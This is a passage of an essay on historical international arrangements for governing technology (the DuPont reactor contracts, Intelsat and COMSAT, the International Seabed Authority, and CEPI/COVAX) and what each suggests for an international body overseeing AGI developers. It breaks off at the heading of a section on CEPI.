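Groves had chosen DuPont in 1942 without a competition, because he thought few other firms could do the job. Under a cost-plus contract, the government paid DuPont's costs and a fee of one dollar. Critics had accused DuPont of profiting from the First World War, and its directors wanted no profit from this one. The company gave the government the rights to any patents, and in return the government agreed to bear the losses if something went badly wrong.

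A contractor paid a fee of one dollar gains nothing by hurrying or skimping. DuPont's engineers gave the first large reactor 2,004 fuel channels, about a third more than the physicists had asked for. In September 1944 an unexpected by-product suppressed the reaction, and the spare channels allowed the reactor to reach full power. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for paying a flat sum when careful work is hard to measure. However, it is a single wartime example, and DuPont had a separate reason to be careful because it had a reputation to repair.

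The low fee also gave DuPont no reason to stay. It asked to leave after the war, and General Electric replaced it at Hanford in September 1946. The change was possible because the government owned the reactors and the patents, and much of the workforce stayed on. In return, General Electric wanted a government-funded atomic laboratory near its headquarters in New York State, and got one.

The government found it harder to keep expertise. When it wanted new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina in 1950, it went back to DuPont, which knew how to design and build them. DuPont again took a fee of one dollar, and stayed until 1989. Union Carbide remained at Oak Ridge until 1984. The government could have replaced either company at almost any time, but for decades it found no good reason to do so, or no easy way to do it.

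### What carries over to AI

Of the proposal's arguments, the one against relying on inspection applies best to AGI. A developer's staff know more about their models than any inspector could learn on a visit, and from outside, a training run for a harmless product looks much like one for a dangerous system. An international body that trained no models would struggle to hire people who could judge other developers' models. This is a reason for the body to build some models, either through a contractor or in its own public laboratory.

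The line between dangerous and safe carries over less well to AI, because it depended on uranium. Nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and in 1946 it had few commercial uses, so a monopoly would have put few people out of business. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but a very large industry depends on them. An international body could leave the chips in private hands and forbid anyone else to start a training run above a certain number of FLOP. A run of that size would then be a violation in itself, like an unauthorised mine. But as methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so the body would have to keep lowering the limit. Barnard and colleagues, by contrast, thought a system covering only uranium and thorium would probably stay valid for a decade or two.

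Spreading facilities among nations would be riskier for AI than for atomic energy. A country that seized an enrichment plant would have needed a year or more to build a useful arsenal with it, giving the others time to respond. A government that seized a data centre holding a finished model could use the model almost at once, unless the body had found a way to lock the weights. Copies in several countries would keep any one of them from getting ahead, but would also give each host state the chance to run the model as it liked.

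Writers differ over why the plan matters for later technologies. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* qualifies this finding by noting that the world had already seen atomic bombs destroy cities. AI may do nothing so visible before governments have to decide.

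*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. That was part of the reason, but the Soviet Union would also have had to give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Countries without a leading AI developer might react the same way to an American plan that kept the most capable models in the United States during a long transition.

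Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the story to superintelligent AI, suggests that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The history supports this, because the IAEA exists and the Authority never did. But partial measures slowed the spread of the bomb, while the original plan was meant to keep it out of national hands altogether. Three countries had the bomb by the time the IAEA opened in 1957, and governments that fear the first AGI may not want to wait that long.

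Truman could offer to put America's atomic plants under international control because his government owned them. An American president who wanted to make the same offer with AI would first have to buy or seize the models and data centres from private companies. An AI developer is also unlikely to work for a fee of one dollar, as DuPont did when it built plutonium reactors in the 1940s. DuPont had no commercial use for the reactors, whereas OpenAI could sell whatever it built for an international body to its existing customers.

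## Intelsat and COMSAT, 1962 to 1979

In August 1964, eighteen years after Baruch's speech, the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, an international body that did own and run an important new technology. Its satellites relayed telephone calls and television between continents. The first launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered the globe, in time to broadcast the moon landing, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

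A committee of members decided what Intelsat would build and how much it would spend. An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), managed the system for the committee. COMSAT was also the American member of the committee, with more than half the votes. Other companies, nearly all of them American, designed and built the satellites under contracts that COMSAT signed.

### Why Washington rejected AT&T's plan

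In 1960 AT&T owned most of the American telephone network and carried almost all the country's international calls. That summer it told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry, that it planned to build its own satellite system. Forethought thinks this would probably have been the fastest way to get an international system working.

AT&T wanted to use satellites at medium altitude. These move across the sky, so a system needs many of them, and ground stations need expensive antennas that can follow them. A geostationary satellite, at about 36,000 kilometres, circles the Earth once a day and so stays above the same spot. Three can cover nearly all the inhabited world, and the ground stations are simpler. But the satellites are harder to launch, and a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and down, a delay that engineers feared callers would find unbearable.

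Most overseas calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The Kennedy administration wanted to reach them for political reasons, and it wanted a quick success in space after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit in April 1961. The State Department did not want a telephone company negotiating with foreign governments about something this important, and other American firms complained that AT&T would have a monopoly.

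The State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership, while the Defense Department preferred a private company because it thought that would be quicker. In August 1962 Congress settled on a private company with a public mission to set up a global satellite system with other countries.

### COMSAT's owners and directors

COMSAT (1978) dates its founding to 1 February 1963. It raised $200 million by selling shares, half to the public and half to telecommunications carriers. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, AT&T held 29% of the shares. The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the public shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three. AT&T therefore had considerable influence, but neither it nor the government could control the company.

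The carriers also owned undersea cables, which competed with satellites for the same calls, and they planned to lay many more by 1966. They therefore stood to gain if satellites did only moderately well. Ted Westfall, an executive of the carrier ITT, later told the COMSAT History Project, an oral history of the company, that there was "no question" that the carriers' directors had a conflict of interest.

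### The change to geostationary satellites

In early 1964, COMSAT had not yet committed to geostationary satellites. It was considering several designs, including one with 24 satellites at medium altitude, and planned to choose in September 1965.

Syncom, a series of experimental satellites that Hughes Aircraft built for NASA, changed the engineers' minds. The second reached a synchronous orbit in 1963, and tests showed that callers could tolerate the delay. Leonard Jaffe, who managed NASA's satellite communications programme, told the COMSAT History Project that COMSAT then essentially bought one more Syncom from Hughes. This became Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite. Jaffe said the European telephone authorities were not ready to accept a synchronous satellite at first, because they had long followed AT&T on technical matters.

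The American military probably did little to bring about the change to geostationary satellites, at least by May 1964. Forethought says the military wanted them for their simple, portable ground stations. But that month Chet Holifield, a congressman whose committee had held hearings on the subject, wrote to President Johnson about a Defense Department plan for medium-altitude satellites. He said that if COMSAT chose synchronous satellites, they would not meet the military's specifications. The letter is in the US State Department's published records.

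Taking the project away from AT&T made the change easier, because COMSAT had no medium-altitude design of its own to defend. But NASA paid for the tests that settled the question, and AT&T might also have switched after seeing the results.

### Negotiating from strength

The Americans negotiated first with Western Europe and Canada, and insisted on including Japan and Australia. They avoided the United Nations because they expected poorer countries to demand one vote per country there, and expected the Soviet Union to cause delay.

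The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) plainly stated the reason for hurrying. The United States had a monopoly on the rockets and satellite technology, so its bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". European governments knew that the Americans would dominate at first. The paper predicted that they would ask for assurances about the permanent organisation, perhaps as a condition for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one.

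Even before Intelsat existed, COMSAT, a private company, delayed a negotiation that the American government had agreed to. In February 1964 American officials agreed in Rome to negotiate with a delegation from the European governments. COMSAT then decided it would rather deal with countries one at a time, and the State Department declined to set a date. The Europeans insisted on negotiating together. In March Abram Chayes, the department's legal adviser, wrote in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that the department would be blamed for the result if it pressed COMSAT to negotiate, and that most of Congress wanted the department to stay out. A week later he told the Europeans that an American delegation would come in April.

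Meanwhile, the Defense Department was trying to reserve half of the system for American government use. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join on those terms. The president's telecommunications adviser, General James O'Connell, warned that the plan would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The military eventually built separate satellites. In this case, one government made its own offer to a contractor that was supposed to work for many governments.

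American officials also met a Soviet delegation in Geneva in June 1964. The Soviets objected that voting shares depended on telephone traffic and gave the United States a majority. The Americans replied that the country that pioneered the technology should have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union made few international calls, so it would have had about as many votes as Switzerland. It stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

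### How the votes worked

Representatives of fifteen countries signed the agreement on 20 August 1964, and it bound eleven of the countries at once, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the terms, which were meant to be temporary. Each country either joined directly or named a telecommunications body to join for it. Britain named its Postmaster General, Japan a telephone company, and the United States COMSAT.

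A member's quota set its share of the costs, its share of the satellites and its votes. Quotas reflected forecasts of how much long-distance traffic each country would send by satellite. The agreement listed nineteen prospective members, and later members could take no more than a combined 17% of the total quota. Every existing quota would shrink in proportion to make room for them.

| Member | Votes at the start (%) | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
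|---|---|---|
| United States (COMSAT) | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Other European members | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought puts the starting American share at 60.1%, but this seems to be a slip. From 60.1%, the share could have fallen to 49.9%, yet Forethought also says that the floor was above half.

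The committee was to seek unanimity on ordinary decisions and, failing that, decide by a majority of the votes cast. COMSAT could win such a vote alone, but the committee could meet only if other members holding at least 8.5 points attended.

Fourteen kinds of decision had a higher threshold, including the choice of satellite, the budget, the charges to users, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's pay. Approval required the largest member's share of the vote plus 12.5 percentage points, which at the start came to 73.5%. All the other members together had 39%, so none of these decisions could pass without COMSAT.

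COMSAT also needed 12.5 points from other members to pass a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5 of them, and any one of Britain, France or West Germany could supply the other 4. The Europeans could therefore block a decision if they all voted together, but not if one of those three sided with COMSAT.

If members had not agreed after 60 days, the threshold for some decisions fell to the largest member's votes plus 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so with their support COMSAT could then overrule the whole of Europe. The match was probably deliberate, since American negotiators had brought in the three countries to offset the European bloc. But the lower threshold applied only to decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites and the basic global system. Later improvements always needed the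 full 12.5 points on top of the largest member's votes.

Newcomers weakened Europe's position further. As they joined, the Europeans' quotas shrank, but the thresholds stayed fixed at 12.5 and 8.5 points. Once newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to give COMSAT the 12.5 points it needed without any European votes. At the full 17%, the newcomers could supply those points alone. Poorer countries that wanted a global system quickly would often have had reason to side with COMSAT.

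The committee took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. Members may usually have agreed, but a member that knows it will lose a vote often goes along in exchange for something else, so the voting rules can matter a great deal even if nobody calls a vote.

### Awarding the contracts

Under the agreement, the committee and COMSAT were to seek the best equipment at the best price. If bids were about equal in quality, price and timing, they were to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to the members' quotas. A European firm with a slightly worse bid therefore had no claim to a share of the work, however much its government had paid in.

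COMSAT invited bids from qualified firms that the members had named. It had to consult the committee before inviting bids on any contract it expected to exceed $500,000. It then evaluated the bids and recommended a winner, and the committee had to approve the contract before COMSAT could sign it. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess designs, and the committee chose among them with COMSAT's agreement.

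These rules mostly did not apply to Early Bird. COMSAT had ordered it from Hughes before the agreement opened for signature, and the agreement committed the members to existing contracts. The price for two satellites ranged from $6 million to $11 million, depending on how they performed in orbit. Payment by results worked well here because a buyer can easily tell whether a satellite carries calls, and for how long.

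Hughes also built the three Intelsat II satellites launched in 1967, which extended the service to the Pacific. The yearly cost of a telephone circuit fell from $32,500 on Early Bird to $11,400 on these satellites. TRW built the next series, Hughes the one after that, and Ford Aerospace the one that followed in 1980. Pelton (2025), a former Intelsat official, recalls that the early Soviet satellites he saw in a Russian museum looked like clunky washing machines and were well behind those Intelsat bought from the American firms.

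American firms won about 95% of Intelsat's contracts in the early years. Between 1964 and 1968, Europe contributed $35 million of the $128 million that members paid in, or about 27%, but its firms could have won at most 5% of the work. By 1972, when the United States was providing 52% of the capital, Intelsat was still spending 92% of its money there.

Europe's experience with rockets suggests the problems a different rule might have caused. In the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), each government placed contracts with its own industry to build part of a rocket. The estimated cost rose from $196 million in 1961 to $770 million in 1968, and the rocket never put a satellite into orbit. Dividing the work this way was only part of the trouble, as ELDO also lacked strong central management. Its sister body for scientific satellites, ESRO, also gave contracts to firms in its member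 states, but ESRO's own engineers supervised the firms, and its satellites worked.

Members' money bought them rights to inventions as well as telephone circuits. Contractors had to disclose any invention that came directly from work for Intelsat, and every member, and any firm in a member's territory, could use it without paying royalties. Firms had this right only when making equipment for Intelsat's satellites and the facilities that controlled them, and rockets were excluded, so Forethought overstates the arrangement when it describes it as free access to all inventions. For example, a French firm could use inventions from Hughes's work for Intelsat to bid for Intelsat's next satellite, but the agreement gave it no right to use them in a European satellite system.

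Other firms might need inventions the contractor already owned in order to use the new work. The committee was to try to get them access to those inventions on fair and reasonable terms. Without such a clause, a contractor could hand over everything it had invented on the job and still keep others from using it.

### COMSAT's double role

COMSAT drew up the annual programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite and evaluated the bids. It then voted on its own recommendations, initially with 61% of the votes. The other members reimbursed its costs as manager and paid it "appropriate compensation" on top, so it had in effect a cost-plus contract. COMSAT could also vote on that compensation, though approval required another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. It also had private shareholders, who wanted a profit.

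The committee could not dismiss COMSAT, because the agreement named the company as manager. Unhappy members could refuse to approve its pay, withdraw from Intelsat or wait for a new treaty.

European governments objected that they had joined Intelsat as partners but had become customers of an American company. They wanted their engineers to learn how to build satellites, but COMSAT preferred to do much of the research itself. Under pressure from the other members, COMSAT raised the share of research spending that went to outside contractors from 13% in 1968 to 50% in 1972.

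The Americans replied mainly by pointing to Intelsat's results. A paper in *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) argued that Intelsat had worked effectively with COMSAT signing contracts on its behalf, and could continue to do so. Chayes had also told the Soviet delegation in 1964 that COMSAT could not impose unfair terms on new members because the president had authority over it. This would have reassured few European governments, because the president answered to American voters.

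COMSAT did get the system working quickly, with one manager and one set of plans. Full global coverage came in 1969, only eight years after Kennedy first committed the country to the project, though the agreement had aimed to have the basic global system in place in the second half of 1967.

It is hard to know whether COMSAT favoured American bidders, because even a fair manager would have given most of the early contracts to American firms, which had nearly all the experience. The dispute over research is better evidence of bias. COMSAT gained directly when it kept research in its own laboratories, and the share that went outside rose only when other members complained. An independent manager would have made the contract awards easier to trust, even if the same firms had won.

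### The permanent agreements

The Europeans had accepted the 1964 terms on condition that they were temporary. The agreement required the committee to propose permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. The conference first met in February 1969, and a proposal from Japan and Australia became the basis for a compromise. Negotiators agreed on a text in May 1971. Two thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973.

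Intelsat's permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and ended COMSAT's veto. Each country had one vote in an assembly, while a board of governors, in which votes still depended on use, supervised the satellites. COMSAT continued to run the system under a contract with the new organisation until 1979, when Intelsat's own staff took over. Members could plan for the handover because they knew when the contract would end.

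The United States had expected to lose some of its control. Forethought says American negotiators believed they had to make promises about the permanent agreements to get control over the temporary ones. They cared most about early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and needed a majority less once the system was working. Europe's negotiators also gained by waiting, since they expected their own industry to catch up. However, the temporary terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States had no reason to hurry. The permanent agreements took effect three years later than planned in the 1964 agreement.

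In the 1970s countries began to set up domestic satellite systems, and regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat followed in the 1980s. Undersea fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to support cheap service to poorer countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

### How much depended on the American lead

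The United States could have built the system alone. COMSAT had the money and had ordered the first satellite before any other country joined. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology, so they accepted a manager and a voting rule they disliked.

But the Americans needed other countries. A satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end, and one end was on foreign soil. An international conference with one vote per country allocated the radio frequencies. Although other governments could not have built the satellites, they could have refused to use them. This probably explains why the United States offered them shares and votes as well as a service to rent.

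The American lead in rockets gave Washington a power that did not depend on its votes in Intelsat. In September 1965 President Johnson issued *NSAM 338*, a directive that barred American agencies from helping other countries build communications satellites unless those countries promised to use the help in line with Intelsat's rules. The 1967 revision was a little more flexible, but it still backed a single global system and let the United States withhold space technology.

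France and West Germany tested this policy in 1968, when they asked NASA to launch two satellites called Symphonie. NASA was willing to launch them for a fee if they were experimental. The two governments took this as a refusal to launch a commercial version. They planned to use ELDO's rocket instead, but it failed again in 1971, and the rocket project ended in 1973. In 1974 they went back to NASA and accepted its condition that the satellites be experimental.

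European countries also wanted a regional satellite system, and the permanent agreements required them to consult Intelsat's assembly first. In October 1970 the US State Department said it would launch a European satellite unless the assembly objected. The Europeans took this to mean that two thirds of the members would have to vote against them. A few months later the department changed its position. According to a department document, the country proposing a regional system would have to persuade two thirds of the assembly that it would not seriously harm Intelsat. With 77 members, Europe had needed 26 not to oppose it, and now needed 52 to support it. The assembly could formally only give advice, but the United States made that advice close to binding by refusing to launch a satellite without the assembly's approval.

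Intelsat's early success and its members' acceptance of COMSAT therefore both depended heavily on the American lead. That lead was less useful for keeping rivals out over the long run. In July 1973, European governments decided to build their own rocket, Ariane, partly because they could not be sure of American launches. By the early 1990s, Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

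## The International Seabed Authority and its mining contractors

The International Seabed Authority, which opened in Kingston, Jamaica, in 1994, decides who may look for minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and, eventually, who may mine them. Unlike Intelsat, which bought and owned its satellites, the Authority buys nothing from its contractors, who spend their own money in the hope of a profit. Their contracts are therefore much more like licences than like Hughes's contract to build Early Bird.

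Companies are most interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Many of these nodules lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, this seabed is "the common heritage of mankind", and nobody may acquire rights to its minerals except through the Authority. The United States has not joined the convention, which has 171 parties according to the United Nations' *Mineral resources*.

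### How a company qualifies

A company first needs a sponsoring state that belongs to the convention. Normally this is the company's home state. If another member state or its nationals effectively control the company, both states are supposed to sponsor it, but the Authority has generally accepted sponsorship from only the state where the company is registered. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), for example, belongs to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, but its only sponsor is Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people.

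The applicant must also show that it has the money and technical ability to do the work. It pays a fee of $500,000 and submits a plan of work, which covers its surveys, its yearly spending and the training it will give to people from developing countries. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a committee of experts, takes applications in the order they arrive and checks each against the rules, without holding a contest between applicants.

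The commission then makes a recommendation to the Authority's 36-member council. If the commission favours an application, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its chambers. Each chamber is a group of members with a shared interest, such as the main investors in seabed mining. Some chambers have only four members, so two votes in one of them can save an application that the rest of the council opposes.

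Blue Minerals Jamaica applied in June 2020. The commission reviewed the application in July, the council approved it in December (DSM Observer, *ISA Council approves Blue Minerals Jamaica Limited’s plan of work for exploration*, 2020), and the contract began in April 2021.

At the end of January 2026, 21 holders had 31 exploration contracts in force, 19 of them for nodules, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). Governments and their agencies or research institutes hold at least 18 of the 31. Chinese bodies hold five, more than any other country's. Private companies became involved only in 2010, according to the Authority's *Exploration Contracts*.

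All 31 contracts are for exploration. Each gives its holder the sole right to explore an area for one type of mineral for 15 years, and can be extended five years at a time. The six oldest date from 2001, and their holders have had two extensions and applied for a third. No one can mine under the Authority's rules yet, because the Authority has not finished the mining rules it began working on in 2014.

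Contractors report to the Authority every year, and every five years they review their progress with its secretary-general. These reviews are slow. In January 2026 the Authority listed nine as completed or in progress, of which two were complete. One of the unfinished reviews covered a five-year period that had ended three years earlier.

The Authority also has little control over who owns a contractor. UK Seabed Resources has two contracts. Its parent went bankrupt, and another firm bought the business. When the secretary-general asked for an update in October 2025, the contractor replied that the transfer was complete. Britain confirmed about six weeks later that it would remain the sponsor. An international body that hired an AI developer would want the right to approve a new owner before the sale.

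### One area for the applicant, one for the Authority

To explore for nodules, a company from an industrial country must propose an area big enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its data on both. The Authority chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its mining arm, and the applicant gets the other.

Suppose the whole area is worth $10 billion. If the applicant divides it into parts worth $6 billion and $4 billion, the Authority takes the larger part and the applicant gets $4 billion. If the applicant divides it equally, it gets $5 billion. Because the Authority always takes the larger part, the applicant does best by dividing the area equally.

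This works only if the Authority can tell which part is richer, but the survey data come from the applicant. Suppose the parts are worth $7 billion and $3 billion, and the applicant submits selected data that make the poorer part look slightly more valuable than the richer one. The Authority takes the poorer part, and the applicant keeps $7 billion. The Authority can ask an independent expert whether the data are complete, but the expert may not know about a survey that the applicant has not disclosed. Any buyer has the same problem of hidden information with a developer.

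An applicant that hides the difference between the two parts gains only if it can also steer the Authority's choice. Otherwise the Authority is as likely to take the rich part as the poor one, and the applicant can expect $5 billion on average. If the Authority distrusted the data, it could therefore choose by coin toss, and the applicant would average half the total however it divided the area. The Authority would lose the chance to take the better part when an applicant had made an honest mistake in dividing the area, but that seems a small loss.

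The rule works less well for minerals in scattered deposits, because nobody can estimate a deposit's value without extensive exploration. For these minerals, the Authority lets applicants offer the Enterprise a share in a joint venture instead.

Fair division also does not determine who benefits from the reserved part. The Enterprise has never mined anything, so the reserved areas are held in what Kallanish, a trade news service, calls a site bank. Seven of the 19 nodule contracts are in reserved areas, including those of NORI and of Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), which also belongs to The Metals Company. A Canadian company has thus used subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga to gain access to areas meant for developing countries. Neither country could have explored the areas alone, and both can expect some income from mining, but this arrangement is very different from the original idea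 of a public mining company.

An international body could ask an AI developer to divide its computers into two clusters of equal power, and the body could then take one for public use. This should work better than it does on the seabed, because the body can test a cluster before choosing. The model's weights don't need to be divided, since both sides can have a copy, but the developer's staff are harder to divide.

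### What a sponsor owes

NORI and TOML first applied in 2008. Nauru then proposed that the Authority seek legal advice, because it worried that a mining accident could cost it more than it could pay. The Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which gave its advisory opinion in February 2011.

The Chamber advised that a sponsor must pass suitable laws and make a serious effort to enforce them on its contractor. The sponsor also has some duties of its own, such as taking precautions when the science is uncertain. It is liable for damage the contractor causes only if it failed in these duties and the failure led to the damage. If a contractor with $30 million causes $100 million of damage and the sponsor met its duties, nobody pays the remaining $70 million. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a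 trust fund to fill it.

The Chamber held rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard because it feared that companies would otherwise register in countries with lighter duties, which it called sponsoring states "of convenience". But a small state with good laws may still lack the engineers to check what its contractor is doing. It may also be reluctant to discipline a company it hopes will bring in money.

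The opinion would be an awkward model for AGI. The Chamber said that riskier activities call for more diligence, so a state that sponsored an AI developer would have to be very careful. But if the state was careful and a disaster happened anyway, the victims could seek compensation only from the developer, and no developer could pay for a worldwide disaster.

### The changes of 1994

The convention's original mining rules, agreed in 1982, were much harder on companies. A contractor had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market. Member states had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine. The rules also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. A contractor owed $1 million a year even before it began mining.

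The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries also stayed out. In 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, governments agreed to drop all four terms. The Enterprise would have to start with joint ventures. The new agreement also created the chambers in the council, which let the main investors and metal consumers block decisions, and it promised a council seat to the largest economy, meaning the United States.

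Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within about three years. The American government signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it or the convention. The other countries had given up the compulsory sale of technology, among other things, without getting the member they most wanted. They probably had to make these concessions anyway, because an Authority without the industrial countries would have had very few companies to regulate. But they could have made some of the concessions depend on American membership, which they did not do.

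### The Metals Company turns to Washington

Under the 1994 agreement, if a member whose company intends to mine asks for mining rules, the council has two years to finish them. After that, it must consider applications even without rules. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the two years ran out in 2023. The Metals Company planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025).

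The Metals Company went to the American government instead. In April 2025, President Trump ordered his agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, and within days the company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under a 1980 law that Congress had meant as a stopgap while countries negotiated the convention. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains that only American citizens and companies can get permits under this law, which is why the Canadian parent needed an American subsidiary.

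In January 2026, NOAA began accepting joint applications for exploration and mining. TMC USA submitted one the next day, and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of this area overlap with areas that NORI and TOML hold under contract with the Authority. According to The Metals Company's *TMC USA Files First Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application* (2026), the application draws on 27 research cruises, including work in these two subsidiaries' contract areas. The company therefore used results from exploration under the Authority's contracts to apply to another regulator.

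The Authority's council opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether its contractors were breaking their obligations. In June 2026, the contractors NORI and TOML took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. They complained that the commission had singled them out without warning and never disclosed its reasons. The Authority replied that the inquiry was within its discretion, which the Chamber has no power to review.

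On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow fair procedures and to give the contractors the information they needed to respond, but refused to suspend the inquiry. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains that the judges would not decide for the Authority whether a contractor had broken its terms, but could require it to decide fairly. These were the first orders in any dispute between the Authority and a contractor, and they apply only until the Chamber decides the case.

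The same month, the council extended NORI's contract by five years because NORI had met the criteria for renewal. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that Greenpeace called this a dangerous precedent. The decision does look weak, but the council had limited options. An extension depends mainly on whether the contractor has made a good-faith effort to carry out its exploration, and the inquiry had not finished. To end a contract early, the Authority would have to prove serious, persistent and wilful violations after giving warnings.

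The Metals Company has a good reason to keep open the option of mining under either an American permit or a contract with the Authority. The permit would keep other American companies out of its area, but only the Authority's contract binds a Chinese contractor.

### The legal dispute

The United States argues that a country is not bound by a treaty it never joined. It regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. In Kingston in July 2026, its delegates repeated that it was not a party to the convention, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Second Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026).

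Opponents reply that the ban on mining outside the Authority has become customary law, which binds even countries that haven't joined the convention. They can cite the convention's near-universal membership and a 1970 declaration in which the UN General Assembly called the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. The United States voted for the declaration, and no country voted against it.

A country that has objected to a customary rule from the start is usually not bound by it, and the United States has rejected the convention's mining rules since 1982. Its vote in 1970 weakens this defence, although it has long maintained that the declaration left countries free to mine until they agreed on a treaty. No court has decided the question. At the July meetings, members of the Authority discussed asking the Chamber for an opinion on mining outside the convention, according to the Earth Negotiations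 Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

Unlike the American government, NORI and TOML have contracts with the Authority and are sponsored by states that are parties to the convention. Their sister company, TMC USA, has signed nothing with the Authority. Much may therefore depend on whether a contractor breaks its contract by helping a sister company apply elsewhere for the same seabed.

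By early December 2026, NOAA had not issued a mining permit. In May, it had certified a separate TMC USA application that covered only exploration. Conservation groups sued in September, alleging that NOAA had withheld the application's supporting documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

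Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that NOAA would decide on The Metals Company's main application by mid-December. According to the company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), that decision covers only certification. NOAA would confirm that the company has the money and ability to mine and that its plan meets the law's requirements. An environmental review comes next. The company expects its permit before it commissions its collection system at sea, which is planned for the last quarter of 2027. The Authority's inquiry continues, and its council will not return to the mining rules until March 2027. Three other companies have applied for American exploration licences in the same zone.

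### Leaving the treaty

The Authority's main threat is to take away a contract, which does little to deter a company that expects to mine without one. The Authority also made leaving more attractive by taking so long to write its rules. Many members wanted the delay, and 45 countries support a moratorium or pause on seabed mining, but a company that has paid for years of exploration will look for another way to earn the money back. An international body that let a developer train a model and then spent years deciding whether anyone could use it would face the same problem.

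The convention's members still have some power over The Metals Company through its partners. Its mining ship belongs to the Switzerland-based firm Allseas. The company's first nodules may be processed in Hachinohe, Japan, because its planned plant in Texas may not be ready. Switzerland and Japan both belong to the convention, under which states should not recognise rights to minerals mined outside its rules. It is unclear whether either country would stop a company from working with an American permit holder, especially if Washington objected.

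Members of an AGI treaty could agree in advance to deny chips, data centres and customers to any developer that left. They would need to act quickly, because a developer could copy a model's weights to another country in hours or days, whereas a mining ship has to spend months at a known place in the ocean. A developer already based outside the treaty countries would not need to move anything, so whether its host state joins matters more than how many other states do.

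The contract could also cover more than NORI's appears to. An international body could require the developer's parent and sister companies to sign, and forbid all of them to use the project's data, code or weights under another government's licence. If any of them did so, the body would have a clear breach to take to court, but it would still need a court whose orders the host state was willing to enforce.

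## CEPI, COVAX and the vaccine companies

In early 2020 nobody knew which Covid-19 vaccines would work, so vaccine companies, unlike the seabed contractors, were reluctant to risk their own money on factories. Two international arrangements therefore paid them to start immediately. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funded research and some manufacturing. COVAX, which CEPI launched in April 2020 with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the vaccine fund Gavi, bought vaccines for many countries.

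CEPI was founded in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It is formally a Norwegian non-profit association, funded by governments and charities. COVAX was not a legal entity, so Gavi signed its purchase contracts. COVAX had 193 participants, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned. The richer participants were to pay for their own doses, and donors paid for those of 92 poorer countries.

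### How CEPI chose developers

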